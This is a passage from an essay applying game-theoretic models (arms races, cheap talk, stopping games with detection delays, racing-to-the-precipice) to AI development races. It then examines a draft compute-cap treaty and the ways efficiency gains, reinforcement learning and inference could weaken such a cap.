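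So far each side has had two choices, to stop or to race. A real agreement might let developers slow down by any amount, depending on how dangerous they think AI has become. Morris and Shin show that this is much harder to coordinate. In their example, two people choose where to meet on a long street, but it can also describe two developers choosing a pace. Suppose each developer wants to match the other's pace, both would be better off going slower when the danger is high, and their assessments of the danger agree 90 percent of the time.

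When A reads the danger as high, it expects B to have the same reading with probability 0.9 and the opposite one with probability 0.1, so it sets its pace at 0.9 times B's high-danger pace plus 0.1 times B's low-danger pace. When A reads the danger as low, the weights are reversed. The difference between A's two paces is therefore 0.8 times the difference between B's. By the same reasoning, the difference between B's paces is 0.8 times the difference between A's. Both can be true only if both differences are zero, so the developers go at the same pace whatever the danger. This happens however small the chance of disagreement is, as long as it isn't zero.

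In this model a developer cares about its own pace only because it wants to match its rival's. Real developers have other reasons to go faster or slower, so the result shouldn't be taken literally. But it suggests that rivals will find it easier to keep to a few fixed limits than to a rule that each adjusts according to its own view of the risk.

### How a few aggressive rivals can start an arms race

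In the games so far, each side has known what the other wants. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, drop that assumption. Two countries each decide whether to arm. If neither does, both get 0. Arming lowers a country's payoff by c, which may reflect political or moral reluctance as well as money. Only that country knows its own c. If it arms alone, it also gains an advantage worth μ. If only its rival arms, it loses d.

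A country whose cost is below μ arms whatever its rival does. Any other country would prefer that neither armed. To see how this works, let d be 10 and μ be 0.4, and let costs be spread evenly between 0 and 8. Five percent of possible rivals are then sure to arm. A country that thinks its rival will arm with probability p does best to arm if its own cost is below

0.4(1 − p) + 10p.

At first p is 5 percent, because 5 percent of rivals always arm, and the cut-off is 0.88. Countries with costs between 0.4 and 0.88 are not aggressive, but they arm as a precaution, which raises the share that arm to 11 percent. With p at 11 percent, the cut-off rises to about 1.46, and 18 percent arm. The share then rises to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 percent. The two leaders can reason through all of these steps before either has bought a weapon. If 1 percent of rivals were aggressive instead of 5 percent,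 everyone would still arm, but after fourteen steps instead of eight.

Baliga and Sjöström find that the chain runs to the end if, for every possible cost c, the share of countries with costs at or below c, multiplied by d, is at least c. They call this the multiplier condition. It means that each step must add enough slightly less aggressive countries to frighten the next ones. If 5 percent of countries always armed and all the others had costs above 1, the chain would stop at once, because none of the others would have a cost below the cut-off of 0.88.

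The chain also fails if one side's preferences are common knowledge. Suppose everyone knows that B's cost is 3. Because this is well above 0.88, B can accept the 5 percent risk that A is aggressive. A knows this, so it has no reason to arm as a precaution. A developer could therefore calm the race by being open enough for rivals to be sure of its motives, even if it learned nothing about theirs. But this openness would hurt the developer whenever a rival turned out to be aggressive.

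### When talk is enough

Talking can help even though an aggressive country has reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show that countries can have reason to say different things, even when the words themselves have no direct consequences. In their solution, countries fall into three groups according to how readily they arm.

| | What it says | When it arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Very tough** | "I am a dove" | Always |
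| **Fairly tough** | "I am a hawk" | If the other claims to be a dove |
| **Normal** | "I am a dove" | If the other claims to be a hawk |

Fairly tough countries say "hawk" because it lets them predict what the other side will do. They aren't aggressive enough to arm regardless, but they badly want to avoid being caught unarmed, so this information matters most to them. When both countries say "hawk", each recognises the other as fairly tough and neither arms, but when one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. Normal countries say "dove" sincerely, while very tough countries pretend to be doves because this gives them the best chance of finding their rival unarmed.

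This works because it removes the fairly tough countries from the group that claims to be peaceful. Fear had spread through them from the toughest countries to the normal ones. A normal country that hears "dove" may still be deceived, but the risk is worth taking if very tough rivals are rare.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of an arms race falls close to zero as countries that always arm become rare enough, though how rare they must be depends on the case. With the numbers used above, their equations imply that both sides hold back about 44 percent of the time if 5 percent of countries always arm, about 65 percent if 1 percent do, and about 86 percent if 0.1 percent do. These odds are much better than a certain arms race, but still far from safe. Even in the 1 percent case, about 14 percent of countries claim to be doves and then arm, because the peaceful behaviour of others tempts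 them to.

Talk alone still fails in a prisoner's dilemma, and Baliga and Sjöström add that their results don't apply where striking first brings a large advantage. Talking also doesn't fix a faulty warning system, which may make a country think it is under attack when it isn't. If a secret lead in AI would be decisive, the race may be closer to these cases than to those where talk works.

History offers examples of each approach. In 1912 Britain tried to prevent a naval race with Germany, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany took a hard line and the race went ahead. In 1935 the two countries agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British, and Hitler signed without intending to keep to it. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963. A country's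 approach is much easier to identify afterwards. The British knew in 1935 that they were taking a risk with Hitler and thought it worthwhile, as a normal country would in the model.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) also finds that a state's statements can change what an adversary believes about its intentions, even when making them requires no sacrifice. The paper models a crisis in which a threatened state can build arms, find new allies or strike first, as well as fight or back down.

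The heads of several AI companies have said that they would slow down if others did. In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, they have all said "dove". A rival can't tell from these statements which companies are normal and which are very tough, and it would learn more if some were willing to say "hawk". This may be why the statements have done little to reassure anyone. A model with a single decision leaves out how a rival's doubts may change as it watches what a company does over time.

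### What people do in experiments

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested whether common knowledge changes how people behave. Participants could take the risk of trying to coordinate with a partner. They learned the payoffs in one of three ways: a loudspeaker announced them to both partners, a messenger told both partners without creating common knowledge, or each partner learned them separately and privately. More people tried to coordinate after the loudspeaker announcement than in either other condition.

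The announcement covered only the payoffs, not either partner's intentions, so in theory both could still have played safe. The experiment suggests that common knowledge of the payoffs still makes people more willing to take the risk. This gives some support to the hope that a public and widely accepted assessment of AI's dangers would make a slowdown easier, even before anyone had promised anything.

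Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009) studied larger groups with a minimum-effort game, in which everyone chooses how much effort to make and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Extra effort is wasted if one person makes little, so groups tend to drift towards doing very little. Earlier players left advice for later ones, and reading the advice aloud to the whole group helped more than giving it to people privately. An AI slowdown has a similar weakness, since one developer that keeps going can undo much of what the others achieve by holding back.

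Experiments on the electronic mail game itself have been less encouraging. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, changed the rules so that players choose whether to send messages and pay for each one. A single message can then be enough for coordination, but there is also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission and communication cost*, tested several versions in the laboratory and found little evidence that voluntary or costly messages made players pay more attention. Some of their results suggested the opposite.

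These experiments differ in several ways from two governments deciding whether to halt their most important technology. A participant who trusts the wrong partner loses a little money, but a government may think it has lost its security, so it may demand far more than two-thirds confidence before it stops. The experimenter also tells everyone the payoffs, which no one has reason to dispute, whereas Washington and Beijing may disagree about how dangerous AI is. Finally, participants decide alone, while a leader convinced by a public ceremony would still have to persuade generals, legislators and company executives.

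Some of these differences favour states. They can negotiate for months, station inspectors in each other's territory and design the announcement with care, none of which laboratory participants can do. They also have more practice at reading each other. The experiments give good reason to think that public information helps people coordinate more than the same information given privately, but they don't show how much it would help two governments. They also deal with what *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) calls mutualistic cooperation, in which people benefit themselves and others at the same time. If either government would rather race while the other stands still, public information won't change that preference.

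## What happens when rivals see each other late or doubt each other

Real developers repeatedly decide whether to carry on and watch each other as they go, whereas those in the stag hunt decide once, without seeing what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which two identical firms improve their technology at the same steady speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits forever. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, falls to zero once both have stopped, and the firms keep earning from what they have built.

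### When each firm sees the other at once

Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, meaning each does what is best for itself. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium both firms then stop at or before a certain level of technology, called the ceiling.

The ceiling is the point at which a firm would stop even if it were level with its rival and believed the rival would never improve again. That is the most optimistic view it could take of the competition, because all its further progress would become a lead. It would still stop at the ceiling because the hazard has risen to match the rate at which progress raises its profits.

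The proof uses backward induction, working backwards from the end. If B has stopped by the time A reaches the ceiling, A's rival really is standing still, so A stops too. The other case is that both firms are still running when they reach the ceiling. A knows that if it stops, B will see this and stop too. If A carries on, it loses out even in the best case, where B stands still. So A stops, and B reasons in the same way. The argument also works for more than two firms, since each one that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice.

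Neither firm has to fear stopping alone, so there is no longer an equilibrium in which both race forever. The firms don't need to promise anything, because a stop is visible and permanent.

The ceiling can still be dangerously high. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, progress raises a firm's profits both by enlarging the market and by taking customers from its rival. Suppose that, when the firms are level, the larger market raises profits at a rate of 0.3 a year and the captured customers at a rate of 0.5. Suppose also that the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4. The firms then reach the ceiling after about three and a half years, when the hazard is 0.8. The chance of a disaster by that time is 78 percent.

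If the firms could bind themselves to stop together, their gains and losses from capturing customers would cancel out, since each firm gains what the other loses. They would choose to stop when the hazard reached 0.3, after about one year and with a 22 percent chance of disaster. But if only one firm stopped at that point, the other would do better to continue. Below the ceiling, the race therefore resembles a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to stop early needs a penalty no matter how well the firms can see each other.

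### When news arrives late

Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random detection delay. If news arrives at rate ω, the delay lasts 1/ω on average. The news is always true, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and not yet been detected.

When one firm stops first, its rival keeps improving and takes its customers during the delay, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, each firm does better to race as long as the other does, so racing forever becomes an equilibrium again, alongside others in which both stop.

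Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with four numbers, which can be read as yearly rates. The discount rate r is 0.1, so a firm values profits about 10 percent less for each year it has to wait for them. The hazard λ is 1, which means that a race would last one year on average before disaster struck. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α of 0.5, and its rival's progress erodes them at a rate β of 0.25. Because the hazard is higher than α, the firms have already reached the ceiling. For a firm whose current profit is 1 a year, the future is worth

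- 1/r = 10 if both firms stop now,
- 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1.18 if both race forever, and
- 1/(r + λ + β) = 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

A firm that stops first starts in the last of these positions and escapes from it when its rival notices and stops too. Stopping first is worth exactly as much as racing forever when the rate of news is

ω* = rα / (λ − α + β) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1/15.

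If news takes more than fifteen years on average to arrive, both firms can keep racing forever in equilibrium. If it arrives faster than that, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

| Change | Critical delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | |
| α rises to 0.75 | 6.7 years | Racing pays better |
| r rises to 0.2 | 7.5 years | The firm cares less about a safe future |
| λ rises to 2 | 35 years | Racing forever is more dangerous |
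| β rises to 0.5 | 20 years | A rival that never stops does more damage |

A higher hazard or faster erosion also hurts a firm that stops first, but only until its rival notices the stop, whereas a firm that races forever remains exposed to both.

With a fifteen-year delay and disaster likely to strike after one year, a firm that stops has only a one-in-sixteen chance that its rival will hear of it in time. Stopping is still worth the risk, because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Even if the hazard were barely above 0.5, the critical delay would be five years, and an AI company could hardly stop development for that long without its rivals noticing. In this example, two firms that are sure of each other's good sense have little to fear from delays in learning that the other has stopped.

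Each firm would like the other to stop first, a situation that economists call a war of attrition. If A stops first, it loses ground until B notices, but if B stops first, A gains ground until the news arrives and can then stop safely. When news takes a year on average, stopping first is worth 4.7 and stopping second is worth 6.9, a difference of 2.2. The difference falls to 0.6 when the average delay is five weeks, and to less than 0.1 when it is four days. Both firms remain in danger while they wait, so they don't hold out long for such a small gain. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once news is fast enough, the average overshoot beyond the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

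### When a rival might never stop

So far each firm has been sure that its rival would follow. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be "crazy", a type that never stops. A sane rival that thought the danger negligible would behave the same way. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh call a firm's belief that its rival is rational "trust" and measure it as the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rival is rational. Odds of 0.09 correspond to a probability of about 8 percent.

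Two rational firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and wait for the other to notice. Either way, a firm whose rival turns out to be crazy loses 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44 compared with racing forever.

The temptation in a joint stop is to let the date pass, keep racing, and stop only on proof that the rival has stopped. Let V be the value of waiting for proof when the rival is rational and has kept to the date. Waiting then costs the firm 10 − V, because the danger continues until the proof arrives. A firm keeps to the date if

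odds ≥ 0.44 / (10 − V).

For a firm thinking of stopping first, the alternative is to race forever. Let F be the value of stopping first when the rival is rational and will follow. The firm stops first if

odds > 0.44 / (F − 1.18).

Faster news raises both V and F, which have opposite effects on how much trust the firms need. Firms lose less by waiting for proof, so a joint stop requires more trust. But the rival also responds sooner, so stopping first requires less trust.

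These two conditions divide trust, the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational, into three zones. If news takes two years on average, the boundaries are about 9 and 17 percent. Below 9 percent, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17 percent, a firm that expected its rival never to move first would stop first itself, so certain disaster is no longer an equilibrium. The chance that two rational firms still race forever is at most the square of the odds at the upper boundary divided by the actual odds. If each firm thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not, this limit is about 4 percent.

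A public commitment can have the most effect in the middle zone, where firms can use an agreed date to work out which of the two equilibria to expect. In the low zone a date is useless because both firms would ignore it.

When a firm puts the odds that it can trust its rival at 0.09, speeding up news about the rival does harm at first and helps only once the news is fast enough. The table gives what each course of action is worth to that firm.

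| | News takes 40 months | News takes 12 months | News takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop on the agreed date** | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| **Let the date pass and wait for proof** | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| **Stop first and hope the rival follows** | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| **Race forever** | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

When proof that a rival has stopped would take 40 months to arrive, a firm does best to keep to the stopping date. When it would take 12 months, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops and the proof never comes. Stopping first is still worse than racing at that delay, with a payoff of 1.07 against 1.18, but it is better than racing at 6 months. The joint stop breaks down once news arrives at a rate above about 0.43 a year, or every 28 months, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only at about 1.79 a year, or every seven months. Between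 those rates, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

In the electronic mail game, waiting for confirmation is ruinous because a message may get lost. Here every message arrives, but waiting is still ruinous because rivals gain by doing it.

With these numbers, the problem arises only if each firm puts the chance that the other is rational between about 7 and 12 percent, a narrow band and an oddly low level of trust. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the band moves to between about 34 and 42 percent, which is easier to imagine between real rivals. Above the band, whenever faster news destroys one kind of truce, it makes another kind possible. If trust is below about 5 percent, even instant news doesn't help. That minimum rises to 13 percent with a hazard of 0.6.

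### What the model leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh treat stopping as permanent because a firm that dismantled its teams and infrastructure would find it hard to restart, and they leave firms that can restart to future work. The pauses that AI labs have tried so far left teams and infrastructure in place, which gives a rival less reason to follow.

The model also assumes that the two firms are identical and that both know how dangerous the technology is. A leader and a laggard might need different amounts of trust, and a firm might doubt its rival's view of the risk without thinking the rival crazy. The three zones come from a special case in which the hazard and the growth rates are constant. The numbers used in that case violate the paper's condition that r be greater than α − β. This seems harmless because the hazard is high enough to keep all the values finite.

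A more important assumption is that the danger ends when development ends. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the danger stay at its highest level after both firms have stopped, as it might if it came from people misusing finished models. Stopping then keeps the danger from growing but doesn't remove it, so firms have less reason to stop. In the example with the captured customers, the ceiling disappears. A halt to training would be much harder to sustain if most of the risk came from models that already existed. In another variant, where each active firm adds to the danger, the ceiling remains at the point where a firm racing alone would stop.

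### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race more dangerous

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors learn late whether a rival has stopped. Learning how capable a rival is can have quite different effects. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

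A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A number called enmity measures how much a losing team minds its rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster to the losing team.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 2, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
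| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 33 percent |
| Both capabilities | 42 percent |

A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rival's can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. Half the time it would have won anyway, and cutting corners would only have made its own AI more dangerous. With these numbers, neither team cuts any corners. A team that knows only its own strength cuts corners if it is weak. The stronger team always wins, so a disaster is likely only when both are weak.

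When both capabilities are public, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without risking being overtaken. Suppose it is ahead by 0.1. If it chooses a safety level of 0.1, the laggard can draw level only by abandoning safety completely, which would make disaster certain if it won. If the leader chooses a higher level, the laggard can overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. The leader therefore chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

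Openness is sometimes safer than secrecy. When enmity is low and capability counts for little compared with taking risks, disaster is more likely if teams know only their own strength than if they know everyone's. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when teams know no one's strength, 78 percent when they know only their own, and 67 percent when they know everyone's. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ of 2, the chances are 60, 67 and 67 percent in the same order, so what competitors know about each other makes little difference in a crowded race. In the version published in 2016, Armstrong and colleagues offer the result as a guide to policy only if it holds up in more realistic models.

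### Close races and lucky ones

One unrealistic feature is that the team with the best score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the same basic model, with two states as the competitors. A number they call decisiveness, m, determines how much a lead in performance is worth. The state with performance k₁ beats the one with k₂ with probability

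e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

A competitor with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time if m is 1, 92 percent if m is 5, and over 99 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer. States that learn they are far apart compete less, since the laggard has little hope of catching up, while states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. If luck plays a large part in who wins, cutting corners gains close rivals little, so openness makes the race safer overall. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6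 and more dangerous when it is higher.

But openness may add little risk in a decisive race. With the same values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49 percent chance of disaster in a race without any luck, whether capabilities are public or private. By comparison, with μ at 2 and enmity at 1, openness raised the chance from 33 to 42 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Better information might have prevented this race. Also in 1957, the launch of Sputnik showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space,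 and the American satellite programme, until then a low priority, became urgent. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race.

These stories fit the model but have other possible explanations. The missile race was mainly a race to build more weapons, while the model describes a race to finish one new technology. South Africa may have avoided a race because none of its neighbours could have joined one.

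The atomic bomb is a better example of how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident a bomb was possible and had a good idea of how long it would take. Secrecy and spending increased, and safety received a smaller share of the effort. This suggests rivals can be most open about their capabilities early in a race, when the outcome is uncertain, and should be more careful near the end.

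AI's place on this scale is unclear. AI companies often overtake one another, which suggests that small leads aren't very decisive. But if Aschenbrenner is right that a few months' lead could be decisive once AI speeds up its own development, announcing that two rivals are level could be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a race is riskier when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each state then benefits less from its own caution. That condition probably holds for AI, since a second-place model can also escape control or help someone build a weapon.

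### What a commitment should reveal

Neither of these models of secrecy and openness includes an agreement. The competitors choose their level of safety once and can neither stop nor respond to a rival that has stopped. In the models, rivals have a reason to hide how close they are to each other, but no reason to hide whether they are keeping a promise. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information may play a different role where agreements are possible, because states can then make their behaviour depend on what others do.

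A commitment should therefore let rivals confirm compliance quickly while revealing little about each other's capabilities. For example, inspectors could report that every training run last month stayed below a compute cap, without saying how far below, what methods the developer used or how well its models performed. A rival needs to know only that the developer stayed under the cap to decide whether to keep its own promise. It would mainly use the other details to estimate how much effort winning the race would take.

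How quickly the report has to arrive depends on how much the parties trust each other. If trust is high, any increase in speed shortens the time they spend waiting for someone else to move. If trust is low, a modest increase may only encourage them to wait for proof, as when the average delay in the example fell from 40 months to 12. An agreement between such rivals could name a party to stop first instead of relying on a shared date. Fudenberg and Koh find that when news is instant but trust is imperfect, an arrangement with a leader and a follower is the only way to be sure that two rational firms won't race to disaster. The leader's rival may never have intended to follow, but with instant news the leader finds out immediately. It then loses very little if it can restart, which the model doesn't allow.

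Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy about capability can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to agree on anything. Secrecy also conflicts with the case for sharing test results. Pooling the results may partly resolve this conflict. A joint body could announce that models of a certain size can help to design a pathogen, without saying whose model did it. Everyone would then learn how dangerous the technology was without learning who was ahead.

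Revealing a lead can also help, because a laggard that knows it is far behind may accept an offer to give up. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager (2022), analyses a pact of this kind, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. No one has to enforce the pact, because keeping it is in each side's own interest.

AI companies already publish test scores with each new model, so they know roughly where their rivals' products stand. They don't know how good their rivals' unreleased models are, and these matter most to a race. Inspectors could perhaps confirm that an unreleased model respects a compute cap by counting the chips used to train it and the hours they ran. But to confirm that it respects a capability limit, they would have to measure what it can do, which is the information that a developer near the front of a close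 race has most reason to keep from its rivals.

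## What to limit: compute, chips or capabilities

Two developers that promise to limit their AI development also have to agree on what would break the promise. Suppose both promise not to build dangerous models, and B then trains one that A finds alarming and B considers harmless. B thinks it has kept its promise, but A thinks B is racing and gets ready to race too. An inspector can tell them what B built, but not whether it counts as dangerous, because they never agreed on a definition.

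The easiest limits to agree on are counts of operations, chips or gigawatts. But people are afraid of what a model might do, which is much harder to measure. Developers will also put their effort into whatever a limit doesn't cover, so negotiators have to think about where that effort would go.

### A treaty built on a compute cap

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, have drafted a treaty based on a compute cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

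They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the working rules are numerical limits on training. Exceeding them without permission counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The international ban on blinding laser weapons, which they cite as a precedent, covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so two countries could agree on what a laser does but disagree about what it was designed for.

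| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs advance notice, approved methods, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |

The earlier example, a model with 100 billion parameters, would need six times the limit. A model with 40 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens needs 9.6 × 10²³ operations, just under the limit. Developers had already exceeded the limit when Scher and colleagues wrote. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and because they expect developers to get more capability from each operation in future.

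The last row of the table covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can't undo those releases, but it can stop people from using the models as a starting point for much better ones.

A compute limit needs rules for counting operations, because chips can do more operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers. The draft counts the operations a run performs or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its total by switching formats.

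Enforcing the cap requires knowing where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Chips in different buildings count as one group if a fast link joins them or if they work on the same task. A cluster small enough to go undeclared could reach the lower training threshold quickly, but the upper one only slowly. At a speed that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the lower threshold, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the upper one.

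Both governments could read these rules the same way and could probably check compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given a serious effort.

The draft also restricts research, where a breach is much harder to define. Scher and colleagues want to stop work on better methods for training general models while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, so governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also look for unapproved methods in the training runs they supervise, since a new method would suggest forbidden research. But a more efficient way to train a driving system might also be a more efficient way to train a language model.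 If one government discovered such a project in the other country, the two could reasonably disagree about whether it was a breach.

### How a fixed cap weakens

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they consider it necessary because better methods let developers do more with the same compute. They cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year.

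Effective compute measures a training run by how much compute today's methods would need to get the same result. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a cap of C permits

C × gᵗ

of effective compute after t years, or g² times the original amount after two. The table applies this to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column gives the time that sixteen H100s would need, two years from now, to match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today.

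| Yearly gain (g) | Effective compute after two years | Cap needed to stand still | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 6 | 36 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 16 | 256 times | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

In the bottom row, the whole system fails, not only the cap. A run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission, would achieve what takes about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. That is more than the draft allows anyone to use, and not far short of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

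Estimates of g vary widely. Three is at the low end, others are around 6, and some run from 16 to 60. At 60, the cap would permit 3,600 times as much effective compute after two years. The estimates probably differ partly because researchers count different things. Counting only better algorithms gives a lower figure than also counting better data, or small models that learn from the answers of large ones. The broader count matters more for a treaty, since a cap on compute limits none of these.

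Progress in efficiency also comes in jumps. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. A jump like that might weaken the cap without warning, whereas if efficiency tripled steadily every year, the treaty's administrators could see the cap weakening and act in time.

A fixed cap on training compute would still slow the growth of effective compute, even though efficiency gains would weaken the cap over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for frontier training runs has been growing by a factor of four to five a year. With g at 3, effective compute has therefore grown by a factor of 12 to 15 a year, and a fixed cap would cut that factor to 3. This assumes that efficiency research would continue at the same speed. It might speed up, because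 it would be the main way left to get ahead, or slow down, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. However, a cap on the size of a single run wouldn't limit how many small experiments they could do.

One remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. Under the draft, the head of the coalition's technical body can do this immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. If researchers in either country had just found a better method, that country could veto the change to keep its advantage.

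### Training that looks like something else

In the simplest kind of training, the developer adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts text better. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Most of the compute may go into generating the attempts, which involves running the model in the same way as when a customer uses it.

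Suppose a model with 40 billion parameters, older than the treaty, writes a trillion tokens of attempts, and its developer then trains it on the best tenth of them. Running a model takes about two operations for each parameter and token, compared with six for training, so writing the attempts takes 8 × 10²² FLOP and the training uses 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. If the attempts count, the total is 1.04 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the limit for older models. If only the training counts, the developer has used about a quarter of the limit.

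The draft treats reinforcement learning as training, which plausibly includes generating the model's attempts at tasks. But the developer could have had another model write those attempts a month earlier and called them a dataset. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to treat such cases, or each would decide them in its own favour. They would also need to agree on whether ten small training runs in a row count as one large one.

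Inference, the running of a finished model, is a larger gap in a cap on training compute. A model can often solve harder problems if it gets more computing power while it works, for example to reason at length or to try a hundred solutions and keep the best. This doesn't count as training because it doesn't change the model's parameters, so a developer that had reached the cap could use its remaining chips to let the model reason for longer.

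Scher and colleagues think their plan would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but they see OpenAI's o-series, a family of models that benefit from longer reasoning, as an early sign that it could go out of date. Once someone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, a treaty has to control inference as well, which they concede would be more invasive. Businesses use the same chips to answer customers' questions, which are often confidential.

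### The cruisers of the 1920s

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows what can happen when a limit leaves something out. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap their total battleship tonnage, with limits of 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan.

On paper, the limit was clear. Navies had measured the weight of ships in different ways, so the treaty defined a standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel. Scher and colleagues point out that the treaty also named the ships to be scrapped, and that the parties gave each other inventories of their tonnage.

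The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but a country could build as many as it liked. The navies competed in cruisers instead of battleships, and many of the new ships were as large as the treaty allowed. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to cap total cruiser tonnage. A treaty signed in London in 1930 capped it for the three largest navies but exempted ships of 600 tons or less, so Japan designed torpedo boats to fit under that limit. They carried so many weapons for their size that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in bad weather in 1934. Later that year Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

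The treaty had nonetheless held back battleship building for more than a decade. It shifted competition to cruisers, which was less threatening because a cruiser couldn't do a battleship's job. The competition that follows a compute cap may not be less threatening, because a cap pushes effort towards better training methods. These make every existing chip more useful, and nobody can scrap a method once it is known.

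### Limits on what a model can do

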